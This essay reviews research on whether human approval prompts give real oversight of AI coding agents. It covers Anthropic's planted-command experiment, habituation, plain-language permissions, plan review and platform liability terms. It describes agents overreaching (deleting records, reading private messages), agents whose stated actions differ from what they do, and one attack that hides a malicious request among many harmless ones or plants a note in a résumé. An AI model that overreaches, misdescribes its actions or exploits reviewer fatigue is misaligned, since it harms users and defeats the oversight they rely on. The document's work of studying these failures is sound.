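Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one ordinary approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

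Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%, and the other 910 approved it. With a sample this large, chance would typically move the result by only about two percentage points either way. (An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.)

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people rather than the same people as they tire. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when the command appeared. If it didn't, the late group may have included more people who approve everything quickly, since they get through more prompts.

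The 17% is arguably the more worrying number. If every tester had been as alert as the early group, about five in six would still have approved the command, so fatigue within a session can't explain most of the approvals. Some testers may have read the command without recognising the danger. Others may have already been in the habit of clicking "yes" in similar tools, or thought that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. The published results include only the testers' decisions, so they can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

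### Reasons to doubt the number

Anthropic published the experiment to justify a product change. A week later it made automated review the default for new sessions on several of its plans, and a low score for human reviewers strengthened the case for the change. The company doesn't list the commands it used, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. A command that deletes a home directory is much easier to catch than an ordinary-looking build command that runs a hidden script.

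Willison (2026), a programmer outside the company, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog entry about the announcement, that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely. He is more sceptical of the company's claims about resisting planted instructions and wants independent confirmation. The finding about people needs independent confirmation too, because a single company commissioned the study and reported it without the underlying data.

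The 13.6% could understate how often the same people would refuse on a project they cared about. A tester who lets an agent delete files in a throwaway project may be careless, or may have judged correctly that the files don't matter. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. But knowing that someone was evaluating them might have made the testers more careful than usual.

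An experiment on approval prompts could give participants something to lose by paying them a bonus that shrinks with every dangerous command they approve. In 2019, Busse and colleagues added a monetary incentive when they repeated an earlier study of habituation to security warnings, according to *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026).

Higher stakes probably wouldn't solve the problem completely. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) cites a study of an online banking site where 53% of participants continued past the security warnings and entered their passwords. Low stakes also don't readily explain why testers caught fewer commands late in a session, since the environment was just as artificial at the start.

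The last objection matters most for operators who can't program. Anthropic describes the participants as "paid professional testers" and, in the caption of a chart that Willison reproduces, as "paid developers". Neither description suggests people who have never written code, and the company gives no results by level of experience. The 13.6% figure comes from a more technical group, so nobody can use it to estimate how often a shop owner on Lovable or Replit would catch a dangerous request.

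This experiment is more realistic than others in that the dangerous request was rare. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, participants refused 45% of unsafe requests, but their only task was to judge requests, and six of the 12 they saw were malicious. Anyone in that position soon learns to expect malicious requests. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare, as they are in ordinary use.

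### Approving 97% of prompts

Anthropic also published figures from real use of Claude Code, whose users are mostly developers. These users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many people click by reflex, though it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

That concession weakens the inference considerably. When nearly every request is harmless, a perfect reviewer approves nearly everything too. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and three invented reviewers each refuse 30:

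| Invented reviewer | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and understands it | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses 30 at random (average result) | 0.3 of 10 | 29.7 of 990 | 97% | 3% |
| Refuses 30 harmless requests that look alarming | 0 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 97% | 0% |

The careful reviewer's 20 other refusals might have been of harmless actions the user no longer wanted. All three reviewers have the same approval rate, although one catches every harmful request and another catches none. This is possible because the overall refusal rate is *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*, where *p* is the harmful share of requests, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false refusal rate. If *p* is 1%, raising the catch rate from zero to 100% raises the overall refusal rate by only one percentage point.

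The two published refusal rates come from different people in different settings. The 3% rate covers all requests in real projects, including any harmful ones, and counts a heavy user once for every prompt. The 13.6% rate counts each tester once, for a single planted dangerous command. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that people are four to five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one, or that they can tell the two apart.

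Anthropic doesn't report how often the same 1,053 testers refused ordinary prompts, which would be the right comparison. This matters especially for the late group. If testers were refusing about 5% of all prompts by then, they weren't distinguishing dangerous commands from routine ones.

Many users skip at least some approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules with practically the same effect, such as one allowing any command that starts Python. Like the `setup.py` command earlier, a Python program can do almost anything the user's account can.

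In a session without prompts, the user cannot catch a dangerous request before it runs, however carefully they would have read it. The 97% approval rate also excludes those sessions. If the people who switch prompts off would otherwise have approved nearly everything, the figure slightly overstates how selective users are as a whole.

These users may have sensible reasons. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes their choice to the hundreds of prompts they would otherwise have to answer in a session. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, participants took a median of 16.3 seconds to judge even the simplest prompt. At that speed, someone who received 200 prompts in a day would spend about 54 minutes on them, nearly all of it checking harmless commands.

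### How repetition dulls attention

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence, as when people stop hearing a clock tick. It differs from tiredness because a person can be wide awake and still barely notice a familiar dialog box.

Researchers have observed this in the brain. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* describes an experiment that used functional magnetic resonance imaging to track brain activity while participants looked at security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing centre fell significantly with repeated exposure. This suggests that part of the decline happens before a person thinks about what the warning means, so telling people to concentrate may not help much.

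Habituation can also spread to warnings a person has never seen. *Misinformation Warning Labels* (2021), a study of warnings on Twitter posts, cites earlier research in which habituation to one stimulus carried over to new ones that looked similar. This is a serious problem for approval prompts because a command that deletes a customer table usually appears in the same box, with the same buttons, as the harmless commands before it. Only the text, which people have stopped reading, is different.

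*Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* reports that people's attention to warnings recovers after some time without them, and that changing the warnings' appearance slows the decline in attention. Replit's approval prompt at publishing appears rarely, so people should be more likely to pay attention to it. Changing how a prompt looks would presumably help an operator look at a command again, but it wouldn't help them understand it.

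Seeing an agent do good work can have a similar effect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a series of tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained silent defects, which passed the available checks but broke a requirement. When the task just before had failed visibly, participants found and fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect, they did so in 1 of 11. The numbers are small, and the study tested code review rather than approval prompts, but the results suggest that the caution people gain from a failure can fade after a single correct task.

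*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how such a decline would affect approval prompts. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. If the limit is 25 reviews, the chance is down to 50% by the 50th review. With that limit, asking the reviewer about every action lets 57% of dangerous actions through. Asking about only 64% of all actions lets 42% through, even though the reviewer never sees some of the dangerous ones.

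An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious request among many harmless ones. In the simulation, an attack with 50 harmless requests succeeded 40% of the time when the system asked about most routine actions.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it on people, so the simulation can't show that real reviewers behave this way. Anthropic's experiment supports the direction of the curve but suggests it should start much lower, because testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early on, while Turan's curve starts at 100%. Those results suggest that asking people less often might triple their catch rate and still leave them approving five out of six dangerous commands.

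### What developers say about their own reading

Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, 31.8% said they checked the named file, 25.2% said they looked mainly at the command or title, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Some gave more than one answer.

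These answers depend on how the question is worded. Fewer than half of the respondents said they read permissions carefully, yet 70.1% of the same people said elsewhere in the survey that they paid close attention to them. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher because people were reporting on themselves.

In the interviews, one practitioner described worrying about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. If each prompt takes 16 seconds to judge and a new one arrives every 10, nobody can judge them all. A practitioner who did read each request before deciding found it exhausting.

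Many people therefore give some requests more attention than others. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. This is a reasonable strategy for a programmer, who can often spot such a request at a glance. But only 13.6% of the testers refused a clearly dangerous command, far fewer than we would expect if most had applied this strategy successfully. The testers may have differed from the practitioners surveyed, or the practitioners may have described what they intend to do rather than what they do.

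An operator who can't program has trouble saving their attention for deletions and unexpected commands. They would have to know that `unlink` deletes a file, for example, and almost every command is unexpected to someone who has never seen one.

### Whether non-programmers would do better or worse

No published experiment appears to have shown shell commands to people who cannot program and measured which ones they refused. Yan studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds, but they judged everyday actions described in plain language. *RACONTEUR* (2024) tested a tool that explains commands, using 20 malicious and 20 benign real shell commands, but its participants assessed the explanations and didn't decide whether a command should run. Any claim about how people who cannot program would handle a dangerous command is therefore an inference.

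People who cannot program would presumably catch fewer dangerous requests than programmers. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) argue in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* that experienced developers may be able to inspect and validate generated code, while people with limited programming knowledge may have difficulty finding its vulnerabilities. Results from Dissanayake and colleagues are consistent with this. Beginners found and fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, compared with 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced programmers.

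Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference in that study, which suggests that months of using the platform don't make up for a lack of programming skill. Participants also judged their own success poorly, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed a silent defect.

This is only indirect evidence about operators on vibe-coding platforms. Just six of the participants were beginners, and all six could read and write simple scripts. Applying the trend to people who cannot program means extrapolating both to a lower skill level and from reviewing finished code to approving a command.

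There are also reasons to expect non-programmers to refuse more often. An unfamiliar command can be alarming, and a new user hasn't yet clicked through thousands of harmless prompts. Non-programmers may also be less inclined to trust a process just because it looks technically normal. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 303 people in nine scenarios where a compromised agent deceived its user, for instance by recommending a job candidate because of a hidden note in a résumé. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, and people with IT or technical expertise were often more easily deceived than others. The researchers think experts paid too much attention to the agent's process and too little to its content. Generally sceptical people noticed more attacks.

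Non-experts may also do well when they can see what the agent is doing. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising an agent that operated websites with manipulative designs. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising the agent, although they paid less attention to the rest of the page. An ordinary person can understand much more from a web page than from a shell command, so this result probably applies more to Replit's test copy of an app than to a prompt containing `npm run db:push`.

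An operator who refuses whatever looks strange also blocks commands the app needs, so refusing more commands wouldn't necessarily mean better judgement. The extra caution may also fade. Refusals tend to stall the work, while most approvals are followed by a working app, so after a week or two the operator has good reason to believe that approving is the right choice.

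## Approving plain-language consequences and plans

A platform could describe each action in plain language for operators who can't read commands. Yan's experiment is the closest test of this idea, because its 113 participants worked outside the software industry and read a plain-language description of every action. They distinguished wanted from unwanted actions fairly well, but the actions were errands rather than changes to an app.

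### A simulated day of errands

Participants supervised a simulated assistant that sorted an inbox and calendar in the morning, arranged a ride to the airport in the afternoon and finished the travel plans in the evening. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's request, such as "Book your 6:00 AM airport ride for $35". The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions. The assistant proposed these while trying to help, not because an attacker had planted them. Each prompt showed the data, recipient or amount involved, but the tool's technical name appeared only if the participant opened an extra box.

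Yan compared three permission designs:

- **Approving every action.** The 34 people in this group blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let 94.1% of the required actions go ahead.
- **Prompts filtered by a model.** A model had allowed eight of the required actions in advance and left the other ten actions, including all seven overreaches, to the user. The 44 people in this group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, and 96.9% of the required actions went ahead.
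- **Rules written by users.** Before the day began, 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This group blocked only 97 of 245 overreaches, or 39.6%, and again completed most of the required actions.

People who were asked to approve every action refused 59.6% of the overreaching ones but only 5.9% of the rest, a gap far too wide to come from guessing. Overreach made up 39% of the actions the assistant proposed but only about 21% of those this group approved. Approval prompts can therefore give people without software backgrounds some real control when they understand the action.

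Filtering reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10 without raising the share of overreach that people blocked. With filtering, seven of every ten prompts were for something the user hadn't requested, and participants still approved nearly half of those. They also refused about 11% of the required actions they saw. The model helped mainly by removing prompts about harmless steps, such as searching the inbox.

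### Whether approving a helpful extra is an error

The table shows how many people approved each overreach when shown an approval prompt for it. The totals in the last column vary because only people whose own rule was "ask" saw a prompt.

| Unrequested action | Approving every action | Filtered prompts | Own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 | 37 of 44 | 31 of 31 |
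| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 | 22 of 44 | 19 of 31 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 | 16 of 44 | 17 of 29 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 | 18 of 44 | 15 of 23 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 | 13 of 44 | 15 of 31 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 | 17 of 44 | 19 of 31 |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 | 19 of 44 | 17 of 23 |

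Almost everyone allowed the airport call, which doesn't seem like a mistake. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, whether or not the user would like it. If someone reads "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip" and decides that insurance is a good idea, the prompt has worked, because it left the choice to them. Excluding the airport call, people who were asked to approve every action blocked 68% of the overreach.

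Approving the deletion is harder to defend. An old timesheet has nothing to do with the trip, nobody can restore it, and its owner might need it in a dispute over pay. Yet 12 of 34 people let the assistant delete it. The same number let it read private messages, which also contain things other people wrote in confidence.

Approving something one has already ruled out is a better sign of error. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about similar actions, including whether an assistant should delete an old record on its own initiative. Participants in the group that wrote rules later saw 56 prompts for overreach of a kind they had said should never happen, and they approved 24. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the particular case. At the end, Yan asked participants whether each completed action was what they wanted. Their answers would help show whether these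 approvals were mistakes, but the paper doesn't report them.

An operator building an app also has to know what the task requires. Most people can tell that a taxi to the airport doesn't depend on reading old bank transactions. But suppose an agent adding a booking page asks to "delete the old sessions table". The operator understands the word "delete" and may know what a table is, but can't tell whether the new page will work without the deletion. People in Yan's study could refuse an extra request and be confident that the trip would still happen, whereas refusing the same kind of request on a vibe-coding platform might break the app.

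### Why people's own rules protected them least

Of the 140 rules that participants wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, and participants approved 133 of the 199 overreaches that their "ask" rules sent to them. The "allow" rules let through another 15, so participants had explicitly approved nine in ten of the overreaches that went ahead in this group.

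This 67% approval rate is well above the 40% among people who approved every action. Part of the gap may come from who saw the prompts, since anyone strongly opposed to an assistant reading their messages could choose "never" and avoid the question. But that can't explain the whole gap, because the approval rate would still have been 54% even if people had refused all 46 overreaches that never reached a prompt.

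Chance differences between the groups could also have contributed. Yan recruited extra people for this group after random assignment had finished. The same pattern appeared among those recruited before then, but only 16 of them had written rules. The study can't show why people became more permissive. Perhaps when a prompt appears because of a rule they wrote, people take it as a sign that the safeguard is working, and so are less likely to see it as a question they need to answer.

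Choosing "never" for private information would have blocked two overreaches and no required action, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. The other 25 didn't know what would come up that day, so keeping the option open was reasonable. For spending or deleting, "never" would have blocked some of the errands people wanted done. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one named person and asking about everyone else. A platform could also show users examples of the prompts "ask" would produce before they choose it.

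The result is also relevant to Lovable's "Ask each time" setting. In Yan's study, "never" was the cautious choice, and the safety of "ask" depended on how the user then answered.

Participants reported a strong sense of control in all three designs, and ratings didn't differ reliably between the group that wrote rules and the other two. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight, how well people think they checked an agent's work, from effective oversight, whether they found and fixed the problem. The people who wrote rules seem to have had as much perceived oversight as the others but less effective oversight. A company that asks its users whether they feel in control would therefore learn little about whether its prompts protect them.

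### From errands to software

Yan's paper is a single-author preprint, and the experiment involved no shell commands. Participants spent about 11 minutes on it and knew that their decisions would not spend their money or delete their files. The instructions told them to decide as if supervising a new assistant, which probably made them more attentive than someone waiting for an app to be finished. Yan registered the main analysis before collecting the data, but the comparisons of individual actions and rules were exploratory.

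Comparing the 59.6% with the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's command experiment doesn't show that plain language makes people four times as good at catching bad requests, because the two studies differ in too many other ways. Anthropic's testers were more technical, had coding work to do, and each met a single dangerous command. Yan's participants only had to supervise, and more than a third of the assistant's actions were overreach. The bad actions in Yan's study, such as buying an unnecessary lounge pass, were also less serious than a command that can destroy a project. Any of these differences could have raised or lowered the catch rate.

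To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to show the same actions to two similar groups of people, as commands to one group and as descriptions to the other. Hossain and colleagues came closer to this when they compared ordinary prompts with more exact ones in office tasks.

Plain wording also has to be correct. In the experiment, a researcher had checked every action in advance, but a real product needs software to identify each action's consequences. Yan built a prototype in which a language model reads the name and description of each of an agent's tools and assigns labels such as "delete", "send" or "spend". For 100 tools it hadn't seen before, the model matched human reviewers' full set of labels 69% of the time and their main label 90% of the time. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the model would presumably do better on an ordinary selection.

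These errors weaken any rule that depends on the labels. In a simulation, a "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. When Yan ran the model ten times on each of ten difficult tools, the action labels for five of them changed between runs. Yan concludes that the prototype isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own, and did not test it on tools with deliberately misleading descriptions.

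Coding agents would be harder still, because the prototype labels each tool once, not each use of it. One label can be enough for a tool that only sends email. But a coding agent may do much of its work through a single tool that runs shell commands, and that tool would get the same label whether the command lists some files or erases a customer table. Software would have to label each command separately by predicting its effects, which the filters in existing coding tools often fail to do.

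An agent's own description of its actions may not match what it does either. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise three existing agents on tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it carried out. In one case the agent listed a click on July 4th, the correct date, but the screen showed July 9th selected, so a person who approved the listed action would have got the wrong date.

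Even accurate descriptions of software may not be enough to protect people who can't program. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed plain-language accounts of data analyses coded by a model to marketing and sales staff with no professional experience in programming or data science. The researchers checked the accounts against the code, warned participants on every task that the AI often made mistakes, and offered the best performers a bonus.

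The ten people in the first survey still missed many flaws, including some that could have led to bad business decisions. Several of these flaws took no technical knowledge to notice. For instance, most participants didn't notice that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales ignored holidays, although they worked in marketing or sales. They were better at spotting errors in the text than omissions. This is a problem for approval prompts because the description of a change often leaves out the most important fact about it, such as the removal of a check on who can see the invoices.

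Clearer formatting helped people notice the simplest flaw. The task was to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, and the AI had tested only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this in ordinary paragraphs, and eight of nine noticed it when the researchers set out the method as separate steps. When each step also came with two technical alternatives, only four of nine did. The samples are tiny, and participants were reviewing finished analyses rather than deciding whether to allow an action. Still, the participants resemble users of vibe-coding platforms more closely than developers do.

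### What a plan reveals and what it hides

A plan also describes the work in separate steps. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The company interprets this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That's plausible, especially since people see a plan before any work has started, when changing course is easy.

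But a plan also gives people more to object to. Suppose each step has a 3% chance of drawing an objection, independently of the others, and a single objection leads the user to reject the whole plan. Users would then reject about 39% of 16-step plans, even if they examined each step no more carefully than they would a single request. They may also reject a plan because they want a different layout, not because they think it is dangerous. The rejection rate for plans therefore partly reflects users' preferences and doesn't measure how often they catch harmful plans.

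Plans are most useful for exposing misunderstandings. An operator who asked for a private calendar can see from a plan that the agent will build a public one. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers, uses the term co-planning for agreeing on goals with an agent beforehand. According to the study, co-planning matters because agents left to themselves often fill the gaps in a request wrongly. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let people distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. An operator can refuse a whole approach after reading a plan, which is difficult when commands arrive one at a time.

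What a plan hides is mostly in how the agent carries out each step. Suppose an operator asks for a button that lets customers repeat an old order, and the agent proposes this invented plan:

1. Add an "Order again" button to the account page.
2. Update the orders table to support repeat orders.
3. Remove code that is no longer needed.
4. Test the new feature.

The operator can easily judge the first step. The word "update" in the second could mean adding one empty column, or replacing the table and losing every past order. The third depends on what the agent decides is unnecessary when it reaches that step. The agent may also run into an error halfway through and do something that wasn't in the plan. On a platform where approving the plan simply switches the agent into building mode, nothing restricts the agent to the four steps.

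People can find it hard to tell good plans from bad ones even in everyday tasks. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, asked 248 people to work with an agent on six jobs, including paying off a credit card and booking a television repair. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three were flawed. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, an average of about 13% distrusted the flawed plans, and about the same share distrusted the correct ones. Expressing distrust isn't quite the same as refusing a plan, but by this measure these participants didn't distinguish the flawed plans from the correct ones.

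Some flaws were subtle. In a currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped one. The tutorial had covered this limit, but someone checking whether the plan made sense would have seen both transactions in it.

Letting people edit the plans didn't solve the problem. It slightly improved the currency plan but lowered the average quality of all three plans that were already correct. Working unsupervised, the agent then succeeded at the alarm-setting task 75% of the time with plans that people could edit, compared with 95% with its own.

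A good plan didn't guarantee a good result either. The agent's plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but without supervision the agent carried it out correctly only 6% of the time. It usually failed because it picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people checked each step as it happened, the success rate rose to 23%. The study used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and current agents plan and follow plans much better. The finding about people may well still hold, since a flaw in a better-written plan is presumably no easier to spot.

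Revising a plan can also falsely reassure people. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, found signs that people trusted a plan more after the model had refined it, without getting better at judging whether it was right. The model's explanations did improve their accuracy. An operator who has exchanged several messages with an agent about a plan may feel they have checked it thoroughly, even if they mainly discussed how the app will look.

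Asking people specific questions about a plan seems to help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that an AI had produced for writing tasks. One group had to answer questions about the plan's unstated assumptions before they could accept the result. Another considered how the result would change if a step were different, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

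The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't add to mental effort, although participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. Nobody appears to have tried this with people approving plans for software. For the repeat-order plan, a useful question might be "What does this plan assume about the orders already in the table?" An operator might not know the answer, but would learn that the plan could affect existing orders.

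### When to ask

A plan lets the operator check what an agent intends to do before it starts, whereas many agents otherwise leave the operator's check until the end. After observing existing agents, Zhou and colleagues worked out when checking partway through would save the most time.

Their calculation starts from how errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has only about a 35% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake. Every check takes some of the user's time, but delaying a check means a mistake takes longer to find and the agent has more work to redo. For each possible checking point, the model adds the time for the check to the expected time for finding an error, redoing the steps after it and finishing the task. It then picks the schedule with the lowest total.

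In one worked example, the first two of five steps each succeed 70% of the time, and the other three succeed 85% to 90% of the time. A user who has just checked the first step should check again after the second and third steps, and then only at the end.

In the study, 48 people from a university community, most of whom used language models at least weekly, supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checks along the way, compared with 265 seconds without them, a reduction of 13.5%. Nearly all of the benefit came when errors occurred early in the task, where checking reduced the time by about 29%. Checking reduced the time by about 2% for errors in the middle and increased it by 4.5% for late errors. This supports putting effort into the plan and the first visible result, because a misunderstanding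 at that point affects everything the agent builds afterwards.

Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, and 83% agreed that the checks helped to prevent harmful errors. However, the experiment measured time rather than harm. Its design also relied on the agent being able to redo a faulty step, as it can with a shopping cart. Each check came after the agent had acted, which would be too late to prevent a deletion. Zhou and colleagues suggest exploring mandatory checks for high-stakes actions in future work.

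The check could also show a preview of the expected outcome instead of a list of steps. *Plover* (2026), which describes a tool for steering agents through their plans, includes an early study with six people, one of whom found it mentally demanding to review each step and suggested such a preview. Replit's test copy of an app already works somewhat like this. An operator who saw there that the phone numbers were missing would know to refuse the change, but might well have approved it if it had been described only as "Update the customers table".

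## Who is responsible after the operator says yes

Suppose an operator approves "Update the customers table" and the customers' phone numbers disappear. The platform can point to the approval. Critics can answer that the prompt moved responsibility to someone who lacked the understanding to bear it. Their complaint has four premises:

1. The platform treats the click as authorisation.
2. Whoever authorises an action takes the blame or the loss when it goes wrong.
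3. The operator could not judge the action.
4. The platform knew this.

The third premise holds for some prompts, such as `npm run db:push`, but not for the price of a paid action. The fourth premise is fairly safe as a claim about operators in general. A company such as Bolt, whose quick-start guide promises "no code required", should expect that some of its users don't read code, though it may not know which ones.

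Even if all four premises are true, the result isn't necessarily unfair. People often bear losses from things they couldn't judge. Someone who buys shares in a company they can't evaluate loses money when the price falls, and few would call that unjust, because the buyer knew they were taking a risk. The complaint is much stronger if the operator didn't know about the risk, or if the loss falls on people who never chose to take it.

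### Four kinds of responsibility

The first two premises are hard to assess because "responsible" can mean at least four things.

Causal responsibility is the easiest to establish. If the command would not have run without the operator's click, the click helped cause the deletion. The model's choice of command and the engineers' decision to let it reach live data were also causes, so establishing causation doesn't settle who should pay.

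A person is normally morally to blame for an action only if they had some control over it and some understanding of what they were doing. Ignorance is an excuse unless the person should have known better. An operator who can't read SQL is hardly to blame for failing to read it. They may be to blame for putting clients' invoices into an app that nobody competent had checked, but they made that decision separately, perhaps weeks before the prompt appeared.

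Contractual responsibility depends on what the parties agreed. Someone who hires a car may owe the company for a scratch that a stranger made in a car park, even though the hirer is not to blame. Legal responsibility also includes duties that the law imposes regardless of the contract, and some of these override its terms.

An approval prompt clearly adds to the operator's causal responsibility, but it adds little moral responsibility if the operator couldn't understand it. It changes contractual responsibility less than the complaint suggests, because operators already agree to bear most of the loss when they sign up.

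### What operators have already agreed to

Replit publishes a table that divides duties between the company and its users. Replit takes responsibility for generating the code and makes users responsible for checking that it is correct and secure, and for approving sensitive actions such as publishing the app or changing its secrets (passwords and keys for other services). Replit tells users to treat approval as "a real review, not a click-through" and to read what the agent wrote, especially the parts that handle sign-in and data.

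This is good advice for a programmer, but Replit also advertises that users need no technical knowledge. The closest the page comes to helping people who can't read the code is suggesting that they ask the agent for tests and an explanation of its reasoning, either of which may repeat the agent's mistake.

Other platforms' contracts divide the duties similarly. Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect in August, make users "solely responsible for reviewing, validating, and using any AI Output". Base44's *Terms of Service* (2026) require an "independent human review" of everything the platform generates before anyone uses it, covering accuracy, legality, functionality and security, which is more than most professional programmers could promise about their own code.

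| Platform | Who reviews the agent's work | Backups and lost data | Most the company will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The user | Replit backs up published code and the databases it manages | 12 months' payments, for commercial customers |
| Lovable | The user | Lovable accepts liability for lost data only after its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct | 12 months' payments |
| Base44 | The user | The user must back up all data regularly | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |

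Replit's limit comes from a copy of its Commercial Agreement dated February 2026, which may have changed since. In it, Replit (2026) also warrants that the platform will perform materially as its documentation describes. This could help a customer whose live data the agent changed directly, since the documentation rules that out.

These limits are low compared with what a business could lose. An operator paying a hypothetical $25 a month could recover at most $300 from any of the three companies, even if the lost orders were worth $20,000. For someone on a free plan, a limit of 12 months' payments is zero.

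Base44 also requires customers to cover its losses if someone else brings a claim over their use of the platform. For this purpose, the platform's own actions on a customer's behalf are "deemed to be Customer's actions", whether or not an approval prompt appeared. If the agent exposes a client's invoices without asking and the client sues Base44, the operator may have to pay Base44's legal costs and any damages. The $100 limit doesn't cap this payment, because it applies only to what Base44 owes.

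The first premise of the complaint therefore needs correcting. Under these contracts, operators take on the loss when they first accept the terms, and approving an action later adds little. Removing every approval prompt from Base44 would leave its users just as liable. The approval might still matter as evidence. For instance, Lovable might answer a claim of gross negligence by showing that the user had switched from the protective default to "Ask each time" and then approved the SQL.

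Few operators are likely to have understood the terms either. Birhane (2026) analyzes the terms of six generative AI services from an EU consumer's viewpoint and cites earlier research showing that people don't understand such agreements well and may be surprised by their implications. The study also raises new concerns about responsibility and liability. The services it covers include ChatGPT and Gemini, so it applies only indirectly to app builders.

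Users can even struggle to tell which terms apply. ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks such terms, records in *Personal non-commercial use restriction* (2026) that Replit's ordinary terms in July limited the product to personal and non-commercial use and sent commercial users to a separate agreement. Its *Change record* (2026) reports that an August revision removed the wording about the commercial alternative. A shop owner with a booking page would have had to notice both the restriction and the revision.

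Base44 made nearly the opposite choice in June. Its free accounts allow personal use, but customers with paid accounts may use the platform only for their "trade, business, craft, or profession". Base44 (2026) summarises this in plain language by stating that its premium services are intended for businesses and organisations. A parent who used a paid account for Base44's own example, an app that gives Emily points for her homework, would be breaking the terms.

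### Whether the operator is a moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the person working most closely with an automated system can similarly end up absorbing the blame, despite having had limited control. This protects the system and the people behind it, and can happen accidentally or intentionally.

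One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

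Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish agrees that the operators' actions made matters worse, but she objects that an account which stops there leaves out the designers of the control room, the managers who had ignored recurring faults and the regulators who overlooked poor maintenance.

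A vibe-coding operator approving an unreadable command has a similar problem to the plant's operators, whose reading didn't show the water level. The command doesn't show its effect, and in both cases somebody else decided what the screen would display.

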